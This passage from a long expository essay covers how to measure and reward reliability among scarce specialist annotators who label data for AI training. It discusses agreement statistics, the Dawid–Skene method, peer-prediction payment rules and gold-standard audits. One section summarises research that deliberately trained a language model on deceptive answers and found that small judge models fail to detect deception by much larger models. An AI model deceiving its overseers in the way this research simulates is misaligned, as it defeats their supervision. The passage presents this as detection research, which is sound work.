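or about 0.38 to 0.82. Published studies have the same problem. In *Inter-institutional pathology consultations for breast cancer*, two medical oncologists rated the clinical importance of 80 cases, with a kappa of 0.36 and an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. For two radiation oncologists, kappa was 0.20, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.44, so they may not have agreed beyond chance at all.

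To narrow the interval to 0.1 either way, the two specialists would both need to judge about 250 pairs, which takes 500 hours at an hour per judgement. If all twelve judged the same 50 pairs, the developer would pay for 600 hours and get 66 kappas, one for each pairing of specialists, all about as uncertain as the first. Some pairings would show much higher agreement than others by chance alone.

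### Reliability and validity

Agreement measures reliability, which is whether repeated or independent gradings give the same result. It doesn't measure validity, which is whether a grading measures the quality it is meant to measure. In the rare disease example, two specialists who are each right on 90% of pairs have a kappa of 0.64 if their mistakes are independent. If they share half their mistakes, kappa rises to about 0.8, but their labels are no more accurate.

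Two specialists may agree because both are right, or because both learned the outdated rule. They may also belong to the same school of thought, like two psychiatrists who both put safety before keeping a person engaged. Or they may both be following an easy cue such as length, which raised the scores of padded reviews in the NeurIPS experiment. Agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, but the developer can test for some of them by adding a specialist who trained elsewhere, or by lengthening the worse answer in some pairs to see whether the verdicts change. Statistical methods that estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement also depend on assumptions about which mistakes graders share.

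Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does. If one answer in each pair is better, then whenever two specialists choose differently, one of them is wrong. Specialists who disagree on 18% of pairs must therefore have an average error rate of at least 9%. A low disagreement rate doesn't show that the error rate is low, because two specialists who always agree could always be wrong. Where both choices are defensible, disagreement doesn't show that anyone made a mistake.

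A measure can also be fairly reliable and still useless. Namazov and colleagues dropped their ratings of single snippets, despite the moderate alphas, because a single snippet carried very little information about the outcome of a case.

Some reliability statistics depend more on the material than on the grader. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, wrote short science answers for which the correct verdicts were known, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each answer against a list of ten points. The model got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. A common reliability coefficient, which measures how consistently the ten points rank the answers, was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

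The model's mistakes also tended to cluster. If they had been scattered at random, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470, so the clustering made the flawed verdicts look more reliable. A specialist who repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake could have a similar effect.

### How often experts disagree

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 American pathologists with those of a panel of three internationally recognised specialists. Each pathologist worked alone and diagnosed 60 breast biopsies from one slide per case, which gave 6,900 diagnoses in total.

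The pathologists matched the panel 75.3% of the time. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (cancerous cells confined to the milk ducts), but only 48% for atypia, a borderline category between benign tissue and carcinoma in situ. On one slide that the panel called atypia, 13 pathologists agreed, nine called it benign and five diagnosed carcinoma in situ.

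Before any discussion, the three panel members all gave the same diagnosis on only 75% of cases. Their first diagnoses of the atypia cases matched their later consensus 80% of the time. Elmore and colleagues note that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' do. A pathologist who disagrees with the panel on atypia is therefore not clearly wrong.

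The study included an unusually large share of difficult cases, and pathologists at work can examine more slides or ask a colleague, so they probably disagree less in everyday practice. The pathologists also had some idea of when they might be wrong. They matched the panel on 81% of the readings they rated easier and 62% of those they rated harder. A developer could similarly ask specialists to rate the difficulty of each pair.

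When experts disagree, models trained on their labels can disagree too. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used ratings from eleven intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital, who each rated the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable), using six variables such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and ran all eleven models on 2,600 records from another database. The average kappa between two models was only 0.255, and the least similar pair agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

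One consultant gave the middle rating, C, to 3% of patients, and another gave it to 37%. The models could reproduce both sets of ratings well, so each consultant seems to have followed a consistent rule, but agreement between the two consultants' models was low (kappa = 0.27). Sixty records are very few for training a model, so some of the disagreement probably came from the training rather than the consultants.

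Personal habits mattered less in HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI released in 2025. It includes 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a specific criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time, chance would produce about 65% agreement, so kappa is roughly 0.37.

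Which physician graded an answer explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the share of split cases by 0.06 percentage points, so dismissing them would help a developer very little. But the 2.4% reflects only how lenient each physician was overall. A physician who applied an outdated rule to one disease could still pass an ordinary share of answers. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation to individual cases, but that figure includes real differences between good and bad answers as well as disagreement about them.

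Physicians had separately tagged some of the questions by type of uncertainty. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a question was ambiguous or lacked information the physicians needed, but did not rise when the uncertainty lay in medicine itself. A developer could therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by adding details about the patient, though most of it would remain, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

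Professionals outside medicine disagree at similar rates. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Professionals in each occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work by people and models, taking over an hour per comparison, and agreed with one another 71% of the time. If chance agreement was 50%, that is a kappa of 0.42. The professionals judged style and layout as well as correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for appearance and GPT-5 for accuracy, so two professionals could notice the same strengths and still prefer different work.

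An automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. The grader may have matched them partly by learning tastes they share, so the agreement doesn't show that it is nearly as good as a professional at finding errors.

### Settling disagreements by discussion

Teams often resolve disagreements by having the graders discuss them, a process called adjudication. In a discussion, one grader can point out something the others missed. In the pathology study, two of the three panel members overlooked a tiny area of invasive cancer on one slide, and the panel confirmed the cancer at a meeting. A majority vote would have produced the wrong diagnosis. But the panel needed four full-day meetings after each member had reviewed all 240 cases alone.

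Discussion can also improve the instructions. Namazov and colleagues had four legal experts label three court decisions separately, meet to resolve their differences, and revise the guidelines. They repeated this with four, two and then three more decisions, and defined more precisely when a passage "supports" a conclusion. Such revision removes disagreements about what the words mean, which would otherwise look like disagreements about the law.

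Sometimes experts still can't agree. *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions* describes ten breast biopsies on which local groups of pathologists had failed to agree. Thirteen specialists from Britain and Ireland then read the slides and discussed them at two online meetings, but the twelve specialists in the rare disease have no larger group to consult.

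A consensus reached in a meeting is weaker evidence than the same number of independent verdicts, because some specialists may have deferred to a senior colleague. If the developer records each specialist's choice beforehand, it can measure agreement from those choices and see who changed their mind.

A consensus label also discards information in the original choices. Suppose eight of the twelve specialists prefer answer A and four prefer B. A reward model trained on all twelve choices with the Bradley–Terry formula learns to score A about 0.7 higher than B, which gives A a 67% chance of being preferred. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, training keeps widening that gap, as though nobody had preferred B. Dropping the minority's choices improves the data if those four specialists were careless, but removes a real dispute if they had good reasons.

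In the intensive-care study, a model trained on the majority vote of all eleven consultants scored 0.254 at identifying patients who were about to leave intensive care alive or die there. When Sylolypavan and colleagues used the majority vote of only those consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well, the score rose to 0.438. This is limited evidence for their method, since they describe most of their models as performing poorly. Selecting consultants this way also favours anyone who applies a simple rule consistently, even if the rule is wrong.

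Rewriting a rubric until everyone applies it the same way can also hide a dispute. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how, when a language model settles on one of a term's several reasonable meanings, the others disappear from view and borderline cases become a plain yes or no. Its example is an Iowa school district that asked ChatGPT which of its library books depicted "sex acts". A one-word answer about the Bible hides the fact that it is a borderline case.

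Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement among models can be more troubling than disagreement, because it creates a false consensus. The same could happen with people. If a developer told the three psychiatrists to put safety first whenever their priorities conflicted, their kappa would probably rise. The developer would have chosen one psychiatrist's view over the others', but the higher kappa would look like better quality. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful. A developer often has to choose one view too, but it can record the choice and keep the labels that reflected other views.

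### Agreement with oneself

A developer can also compare a specialist with herself through self-consistency monitoring, the method of repeating some pairs unannounced that Liu and colleagues propose. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. Even when she is careful, she has a small chance, δ/2, of choosing differently the second time. The probability that her two choices match is

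$$P(\text{same choice twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

The usual alternative is to have another expert judge a sample of her pairs. The probability that their choices match is

$$P(\text{match with expert}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta c}{2}$$

where c is higher if both find the choice clear and lean the same way. If two specialists are each right on 90% of pairs when careful, with independent mistakes, c is 0.64.

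The table applies these formulas, with δ = 0.1, to a careful specialist and to her tired colleague, who guesses on a quarter of pairs. The last column gives roughly how many pairs the developer needs to tell the two apart, with about a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

| Method | Careful specialist | Guesses on a quarter of pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated pairs | 95% | 84% | 80 |
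| Check by another specialist | 82% | 74% | 300 |

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using four public preference datasets. For three of them, they calculate that an expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even under very favourable assumptions. The fourth would need far fewer because most of its choices were clear. They also note that a company able to pay for this much inspection could hire the experts to do the labelling instead, but would then need a way to assess the experts. Repeated pairs avoid that regress, and in their calculations gave fewer errors over a wide range of sample sizes.

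Repeats still add a lot of work in a small field. Each of the twelve specialists judges only about 83 pairs, so 80 repeats would nearly double her work. The formula may overstate the number needed, because it doesn't allow for a specialist who judges a pair carefully the first time and guesses the second time. If the tired specialist is as likely to guess the second time as the first, her choices match only 75% of the time, and about 35 repeats are enough.

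By these formulas, repeats are more informative than a colleague's check only if a careful specialist agrees with herself more often than with a colleague, which may not hold for difficult cases. According to figures quoted in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, pathologists who reread their own cases after six months repeated their diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of carcinomas in situ, but only 53% of atypia cases. The pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study matched the panel at similar rates, including 48% for atypia. Much of the disagreement over atypia may therefore come from individual pathologists' inconsistency rather than lasting differences between them.

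A developer who treated every changed verdict as carelessness would penalise honest specialists for working on hard cases. Repeating pairs that several specialists have called easy would be fairer, since a specialist who changes her verdict on those is more likely to be guessing.

A careless specialist can also pass the test. One who always picks the first answer will be consistent unless the developer swaps the order the second time. One who always picks the longer answer will be consistent even after a swap, and one who remembers her earlier choice may be too.

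The test can't detect a consistent mistake because it never compares a choice with the right answer. If the specialist with the outdated rule is as attentive as his careful colleague, his choices also match 95% of the time, although he is right on 80% of pairs and she is right on 90%. When they disagree about a pair that the rule covers and both repeat their choices, the developer can be fairly sure that neither was guessing, but still doesn't know who is right.

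## Inferring who is reliable without an answer key

When two specialists keep disagreeing, a third can help the developer work out which of them is more accurate. If one of the three agrees with each of the others more often than those two agree with each other, she is probably the most accurate. Statisticians have developed this idea into a method that estimates each specialist's accuracy without an answer key. It works if the specialists make their mistakes independently.

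### Three agreement rates give three accuracies

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for problems such as doctors assessing the same patients. In its simplest form, three graders choose between two answers, the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, and each grader is equally accurate whichever order the answers come in. If a grader's accuracy is a, let x = 2a − 1. Then x is 1 for a grader who is always right, 0 for one who tosses a coin and −1 for one who is always wrong. The earlier formula for how often two independent graders agree then simplifies to

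$$P(\text{agree}) = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2) = \frac{1 + x_1x_2}{2}$$

Doubling an agreement rate and subtracting one therefore gives the product of two graders' x values. Suppose three specialists judge the same pairs, with these results:

| Specialists | Agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | x₁x₂ = 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | x₁x₃ = 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | x₂x₃ = 0.24 |

Multiplying the top two products and dividing by the bottom one leaves only specialist 1:

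$$x_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So x₁ is 0.8, which means specialist 1 is right on 90% of pairs. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two specialists, so they are right on 80% and 70% of pairs.

The developer can then weight the specialists' votes by accuracy. If specialist 1 prefers answer A and the other two prefer B, the majority vote is two to one for B. With these accuracies, the odds are only 28 to 27 in favour of B, so the developer might want another opinion before using that label.

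The full method handles any number of graders and verdicts. It gives each grader a table of error rates, since someone may be good at recognising safe answers and poor at recognising dangerous ones. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The computer starts with rough guesses, uses each grader's error rates to estimate the right answers, uses those answers to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats until the figures stop changing. The method assumes that each item belongs to one of a fixed set of categories. *AGORA* (2026) points out that this is wrong when quality varies continuously, as it does in written critiques.

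The estimates also need a lot of data. If the three specialists share only 50 pairs, specialists 2 and 3 might easily agree on 28 of them instead of the expected 31. With the other two rates unchanged, the formula gives specialist 1 an accuracy of 107%. Even if all three judged the same 1,000 pairs, which would take 3,000 hours, the estimate for specialist 1 would be uncertain by about five percentage points either way. Adding more specialists reduces this uncertainty, but each additional judgement takes an hour.

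### Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit just as well

The equation for specialist 1 has a second solution, x₁ = −0.8. The other two values are then −0.6 and −0.4, and the three accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Specialists this inaccurate would agree with one another exactly as often as the good ones. More data cannot distinguish the two cases, because swapping the right and wrong answers in every pair turns one case into the other without changing any specialist's choices.

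The usual rule for deciding which solution to believe is to trust the majority. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to judge models, chooses the solution that agrees better with the majority vote. This is a sensible assumption when trained physicians judge ordinary cases, but it is less safe for a narrow class of cases. If nine of the twelve specialists follow the outdated rule, most of their choices on pairs with that presentation are wrong. A developer who runs the method on those pairs alone will get the reverse of the true solution, with high marks for the nine and low marks for the three who know better.

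### Shared mistakes look like accuracy

The method can also go wrong when most graders are right most of the time. Suppose three specialists are each right on 70% of pairs, but two of them always give the same answer because they learned from the same teacher. Those two agree on 100% of pairs, and each agrees with the third on 58%. The products are 1, 0.16 and 0.16, so

$$x_1^2 = \frac{1 \times 0.16}{0.16} = 1$$

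The formula gives the two identical specialists an accuracy of 100% and the independent one 58%. It has no term for shared mistakes, so it treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy.

Milder overlap, as one would expect in a niche field, can still reverse a ranking. Suppose eleven of the twelve specialists trained in the same few clinics. All eleven get the same 5% of pairs wrong, and each gets another 5% wrong independently, so each is right on 90%. The twelfth trained abroad and is right on 95% of the pairs that all eleven share an error on and 95% of the rest. If the developer applies the formula to her and any two of the others, it estimates their accuracy at 95% and hers at 90%, the reverse of the true figures. In effect, the formula measures how often each specialist matches the group's usual answer, so she loses marks for being right where the group is wrong.

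With a large workforce, the developer could reduce this problem by choosing graders with different backgrounds. That is much harder when only two or three centres treat the disease.

Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method on the panel of nine judge models, whose mistakes were strongly correlated. On one set of 1,000 questions, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. It beat the majority vote by 0.8 points on another set and made almost no difference on two more. On 51 of the first 1,000 questions, all nine models were wrong, so no weighting of their votes could have found the right answer. Some newer methods also try to estimate the correlations, and Kohli cites one that reduced errors by up to 25%, but they still rely only on the judges' verdicts.

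### What disagreement can prove

A more cautious approach makes no assumption about independence, but it proves less. In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) starts from the grading regress, which he calls an infinite monitoring chain. His method checks whether any possible answer key would let all the judges meet a chosen standard. If none would, at least one judge has fallen short, and the method raises an alarm. It does not estimate how good the judges are.

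With two verdicts per pair, the alarm can be based on just the minimum error rate that their disagreement implies. If the developer requires 90% accuracy, two specialists who meet that standard can disagree on at most 20% of pairs. A careful specialist and her tired colleague, who is right 80% of the time, typically disagree on 26% of pairs, which would set off the alarm.

Corrada-Emmanuel's example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench. Two graders, GPT-4 and the combined vote of the researchers who built the test, gave each comparison one of three verdicts. The table shows how often each grader gave each verdict. The last column shows the largest number of comparisons that could deserve that verdict if both graders were right on more than two-thirds of them.

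| Verdict | One grader | Other grader | Most that could deserve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbot better | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Second chatbot better | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| Tie | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 25 | 25 | 23 |

A grader who called only three ties can have recognised at most three real ones. If the grader recognised more than two-thirds of the real ties, there were at most four. The same reasoning gives limits of five and fourteen for the other two verdicts. The three limits add up to 23, but there were 25 comparisons, so at least one grader must have recognised no more than two-thirds of the real cases of at least one verdict.

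Corrada-Emmanuel claims a stronger result from the same totals, putting the threshold at 50% in this paper and at 46% in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025). The counts support neither figure. If the grader who preferred the second chatbot 18 times was always right, the other grader's accuracy on the three kinds of comparison was 75%, 56% and 100%, so both would pass a 50% standard. The method is sound, and the two-thirds threshold follows from it.

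The alarm cannot identify the faulty grader, because which grader is at fault depends on the unknown true answers. Adding a suspect answer key to the comparison does not solve this, because the key counts as one more grader. Corrada-Emmanuel compares the device to a smoke alarm, which shows that something is wrong but not what caused it or how to fix it. The proof also assumes that right answers exist. For the three psychiatrists with different priorities, an alarm might only mean that no single set of answers was right.

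Agreement never sets off the alarm, because some possible answer key would make both graders perfect. Two specialists who both follow the outdated rule are each right on 80% of pairs, below the 90% standard. But they disagree on only 16% of pairs, less than the 18% expected of two good specialists who make independent mistakes, so the alarm doesn't go off.

Researchers who build an answer key from experts' votes usually report how often the experts agreed, and a figure such as 80% sounds reassuring. Corrada-Emmanuel usefully proposes that they also report the highest accuracy the experts could have had, given their disagreements. Readers would not have to trust a statistical model to accept this limit.

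### Paying specialists by comparing them with colleagues

These methods take the specialists' choices as given. Economists and computer scientists have also looked for ways to pay people so that careful, honest answers are their best strategy, even when nobody knows the right answers. This approach is called peer prediction. Gao and colleagues survey many versions, three of which illustrate the main ideas.

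The simplest is output agreement. The developer pairs specialist i with a randomly chosen colleague j who judged the same pair, and pays her if their reports, rᵢ and rⱼ, match:

$$\text{reward}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r_i = r_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Paying reviewers for matching a colleague's answer discourages guessing if everyone else is careful, but it also discourages honest dissent. If each match pays 1, a specialist who prefers B and expects only 35% of her colleagues to agree earns 0.35 on average by choosing B and 0.65 by choosing A.

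The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, addresses this by asking each person for a prediction as well as an answer. Prelec's original needs an infinite number of participants to guarantee that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that honesty is each person's best choice if everyone else is honest. A later version by Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings works with small groups. If bᵢ is specialist i's prediction of how colleagues will answer, and bⱼ(rᵢ) is the share that j predicted would give i's answer, then

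$$\text{reward}_i = \frac{\mathbf{1}[r_i = r_j]}{b_j(r_i)} + R(b_i, r_j)$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they don't. R is a scoring rule that pays people most, on average, for stating the probabilities they really believe. A match pays more if the colleague expected the answer to be rare. If the colleague predicted that 25% would choose B, a match on B pays 4 and a match on A pays 1.33. The dissenter who expects 35% to choose B now earns an average of 1.40 from the matching term by choosing B, compared with 0.87 for choosing A. People who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do, and the rule relies on this.

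Multi-task correlation uses reports on many pairs. The developer pays for agreement on the same pair, then subtracts the agreement that the two specialists' general habits would produce:

$$\text{reward}_i = \mathbf{1}[r_i = r_j] - \sum_s F_i(s)\,F_j(s)$$

Here F(s) is how often a specialist gives verdict s on other pairs. As with kappa, two specialists who call every answer safe get no credit for agreeing.

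### Agreeing on something easy

All three rules have an honest equilibrium, but they also have others in which everyone agrees on something that takes no effort to see. The next table gives the average reward per pair when all the specialists judge carefully, when all choose the first answer, and when all choose the longer one. It assumes that careful specialists are right 90% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that length is unrelated to quality or order. The truth serum figures use a logarithmic scoring rule and assume accurate predictions. The units differ between rules, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

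| Payment rule | All judge carefully | All choose the first answer | All choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 0.53 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-task correlation | 0.32 | 0 | 0.50 |

Multi-task correlation removes the reward for always choosing the first answer, but reviewers still earn more by choosing the longer answer than by working carefully, and doing so saves them an hour per pair.

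Gao and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. They consider all rules that pay people based only on their reports and need no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed. Under any such rule, there are situations in which everyone is better off, counting both pay and effort saved, reporting a signal that is easy to observe than reporting an honest judgement. The rule can detect that graders are observing the same thing, but not whether that thing is quality or length. Experiments on whether people exploit this have had mixed results. Several found mostly truthful reports, but a 2014 experiment by Gao and other colleagues found that participants settled on uninformative answers.

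### Why occasional checks can work better alone

One remedy is to have a trusted person judge some of the pairs. For the rest, the developer could keep peer comparison or pay a flat rate. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every peer comparison rule they knew of, keeping it requires at least as many trusted checks as paying a flat rate, even though it uses more information.

The rare disease example shows why. Suppose the trusted person is right on 90% of pairs, as are careful specialists, with independent mistakes. A careful specialist matches her 82% of the time and one who picks the longer answer 50%. Let R be the bonus for a match, in hours of pay, and p the share of pairs she checks. With flat pay on everything else, careful work is worthwhile if

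$$p \times R \times (0.82 - 0.50) \geq 1$$

because careful work takes one extra hour. If the bonus is 25 hours' pay, the trusted person needs to check 12.5% of pairs, or about ten per specialist. Nobody's pay depends on colleagues, so careful work is the best choice whatever the others do.

Suppose the developer also pays the same bonus for matching a colleague on unchecked pairs. If everyone else picks the longer answer, a specialist who works carefully loses half of those bonuses. The trusted person would have to check 66% of pairs before she was better off working carefully. Even for specialists to be better off all working carefully than all being lazy, the trusted person would have to check 44%. Smaller payments for matching colleagues lower these figures, but never below 12.5%.

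Under flat pay with checks, careful specialists in this example would collect bonuses worth about 2.6 hours' pay for each hour-long judgement, however the developer balanced the size of the bonus against the number of checks. The developer could recover the money by deducting pay for mismatches, if specialists would accept such a contract. Gao and colleagues leave this cost out because they had marks and points in mind, which an instructor can hand out freely. They had used a similar system in a large university class for three years and report that it worked well.

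In later work from the same group, *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) reduce the checking further by making the chance of a check depend on the grade a student reports. For example, if an assignment is known to be hard, a run of high marks is more suspicious and deserves more checks. They prove that this takes less of the trusted grader's time in a model with two possible grades. The best scheme sometimes uses a trusted grade to check one student but not another who graded the same work. Using every available check on everyone would increase the total number needed.

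### Replies to the case against peer comparison

Gao and colleagues subtitled their original paper "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Spot Check Equivalence* that this conclusion depends on three assumptions. First, Gao and colleagues add up payments pair by pair, but ranking workers and giving prizes to the best often motivates effort for less money. Second, they fix the size of the bonus, although a larger bonus can make up for fewer checks. In the example above, doubling R to 50 hours' pay halves the checks to 6.25%. Third, they assume that people who make no effort all see exactly the same low-effort signal.

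Xu and colleagues add that the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion. It applies to peer rules under which everyone would earn more by agreeing on the low-effort signal, even if careful work took no effort. A peer rule has no value under those conditions, so it is unsurprising that adding one doesn't help.

One proposal is to measure the value of a peer rule, which pays workers based on comparisons with their colleagues, by its spot-check equivalence, the share of tasks a developer would have to check against known right answers to motivate workers equally well. In a simulation, 50 workers each judged 50 tasks, with five workers on every task. At a moderate level of effort, a peer rule called output agreement did better than checking 60% of the tasks, and another called multi-task correlation did slightly worse than checking half. When effort was low, peer rules were much less valuable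 because workers were being compared with careless colleagues.

These are large savings for a developer whose trusted person has little time, but the lazy workers in the simulation guessed randomly and independently, so they could not agree by relying on a shared signal such as answer length. Xu and colleagues accept that such easily judged signals may still be a very strong criticism in practice. They give the example of people who label chatbot answers, who can judge how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

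Specialists can now also agree with one another without judging anything, by pasting in the same chatbot's choices. Zhang and colleagues propose that the developer ask a model the same questions and then look for agreement that the model's answers don't explain. Their method compares people only on questions where the model gave the same label. A worker's score rises when their label matches a colleague's on the same question, and falls when it matches the colleague's label on a different question. For someone who copies the model, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

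They tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced up to a fifth of the workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4, and replaced others with workers who guessed or usually gave the most common answer. The new score ranked a genuine worker above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for ordinary multi-task correlation and 68% for Dawid–Skene. In the least favourable tenth of the mixtures of workers, the new score was right at most 77% of the time, and the other two at most 43% and 41%, which is worse than chance. The older methods did well when few workers copied the model, and Dawid–Skene was often better than the new score when nobody did. The correction works best if the developer uses the same model as the cheats. It offers less protection against someone who judges carefully and then blends her view with the model's.

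The same correction should work for length. Among pairs where the first answer is longer, specialists who always pick the longer answer give the same verdict every time, so their reward under multi-task correlation falls from 0.50 to zero, while careful specialists still earn 0.32. But the developer can only correct for a signal it knows about and can measure. To correct for the outdated rule, it would need to know which pairs the rule affects, and a developer who knew that would already have found the mistake.

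### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score models instead of people. Several models answer a question in writing. A separate and usually much smaller model then estimates how likely one of these answers, Aₜ, is before and after it reads another, Aₛ. The model that wrote Aₛ earns

$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

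An answer scores well if it helps predict the other answers. The idea is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess others' mistakes, but someone who fails to solve it cannot predict the right solution.

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, without giving it any correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model was about sixty times smaller than the model in training. It also worked better than having a model of nearly the same size act as an ordinary judge. In other tests, ordinary judge models did worse than chance at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the deceptive model was five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction worked well even with a hundredfold gap. The researchers suggest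 that a weak scorer relies more on the answer it has just read, so a misleading answer makes its predictions worse and gets a lower score.

Peer prediction's advantage over a judge model depends on using a weak scorer. With a seven-billion-parameter scorer, peer prediction scores correlated slightly negatively with correctness (−0.16), while scores from a judge model of the same size correlated positively (0.24). Peer prediction scores also depend on how many models in the group are deceptive. In one test with four copies of a model, honest copies scored higher when one copy was deceptive, but deceptive copies scored higher when two or three were. A much smaller scorer sometimes still gave the honest minority higher scores.

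The theory assumes that everyone starts with the same expectations about how others will answer. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty remains close to the best strategy when expectations differ, provided the pool of participants and scorers is large and representative. Results varied by subject. Average scores tracked average accuracy closely in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80) and biology (0.82), but not in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge the correlation was negative (−0.56). The method worked better on questions that required reasoning than on questions that required knowing a fact.

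Much of a rare disease specialist's contribution is factual knowledge, and twelve specialists are a small pool. A developer could still score their written critiques by measuring how much each one helps a small model predict the others. This might expose a specialist whose vague comments would fit any answer. But two critiques based on the outdated rule would help predict each other, while a critique based on the newer rule would help predict neither.

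## Gold-standard audits and where the right answers come from

Comparing specialists with one another cannot expose a mistake they all make. To find one, the developer needs pairs of answers for which it already knows the better answer. Such a pair is called a gold item, and checking a specialist's choices against a set of gold items is a gold-standard audit. Audits are simple to run, but in a small field they take a lot of specialist time, and the developer needs a source for the right answers.

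### How an audit works

The developer first builds the gold items. For the rare disease, each would be a question with two answers and a record of which answer is better and why. The developer hides these items among the ordinary pairs, in the same format, so that a specialist cannot identify them and judge them more carefully than the rest. Once she has judged enough gold items, the developer compares her choices with the recorded ones.

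Which items a specialist misses matters as much as how many. If the mistakes are scattered, as a tired specialist's would be, shorter hours might help. A specialist who applies an outdated rule would fail one cluster of items, and an hour reading a recent paper might be enough to correct that.

If retraining fails, the developer can give his labels less weight in training. A common weight for someone with accuracy a is ln(a/(1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds that a label is right. This is 2.2 for a specialist who is right 90% of the time, 1.4 for one who is right 80% of the time, and zero for one who guesses. The developer could also dismiss him, but in a field with only twelve qualified people, it would lose a twelfth of them.

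### How many gold items an audit needs

Suppose the developer wants to tell a specialist who is right on 90% of pairs from one who is right on 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of flagging the better specialist by mistake and wants an 80% chance of catching the weaker one. The standard formula gives the number of gold items each specialist must judge:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

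The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and 80% targets. Because mistakes come in whole numbers, no pass mark meets both targets exactly. Flagging anyone with 12 or more mistakes catches 75% of the weaker specialists and wrongly flags 4% of the better ones. Flagging at 11 mistakes catches 84% but wrongly flags 8%. Even at 4%, an audit of twelve of the better specialists has a 39% chance of wrongly flagging at least one.

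Cruder failings take far fewer items to find. With eight gold items, flagging anyone who makes three or more mistakes would catch 86% of people who guess on every item and wrongly flag only 4% of the good specialists.

At an hour per pair, the twelve specialists would spend 828 hours answering the 69 items, and each would nearly double her ordinary workload of 83 pairs. The specialists would also have to write the items, because nobody else is able to. If three specialists spend an hour each settling the answer to each item, the developer cannot test those three on it. The developer then needs 92 items for everyone to face 69 that she did not help to write, and writing them takes 276 hours. The whole audit takes 1,104 hours, more than the 1,000 hours the specialists need to label the 1,000 pairs.

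The figure of 69 also assumes a perfect key. If the key is wrong on a random 10% of items, the better specialist matches it 82% of the time and the weaker one 74%, and the developer needs 157 items. In practice, the developer would have to accept a cruder test or supplement a small audit with a model's grades.

### Which questions make good gold items

Adding gold items helps less than one might expect when people's pay depends on the result. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that cannot see how carefully an annotator works. The company pays her a base wage, plus a bonus if her answers to n gold items (called "golden questions" in the paper) pass a test.

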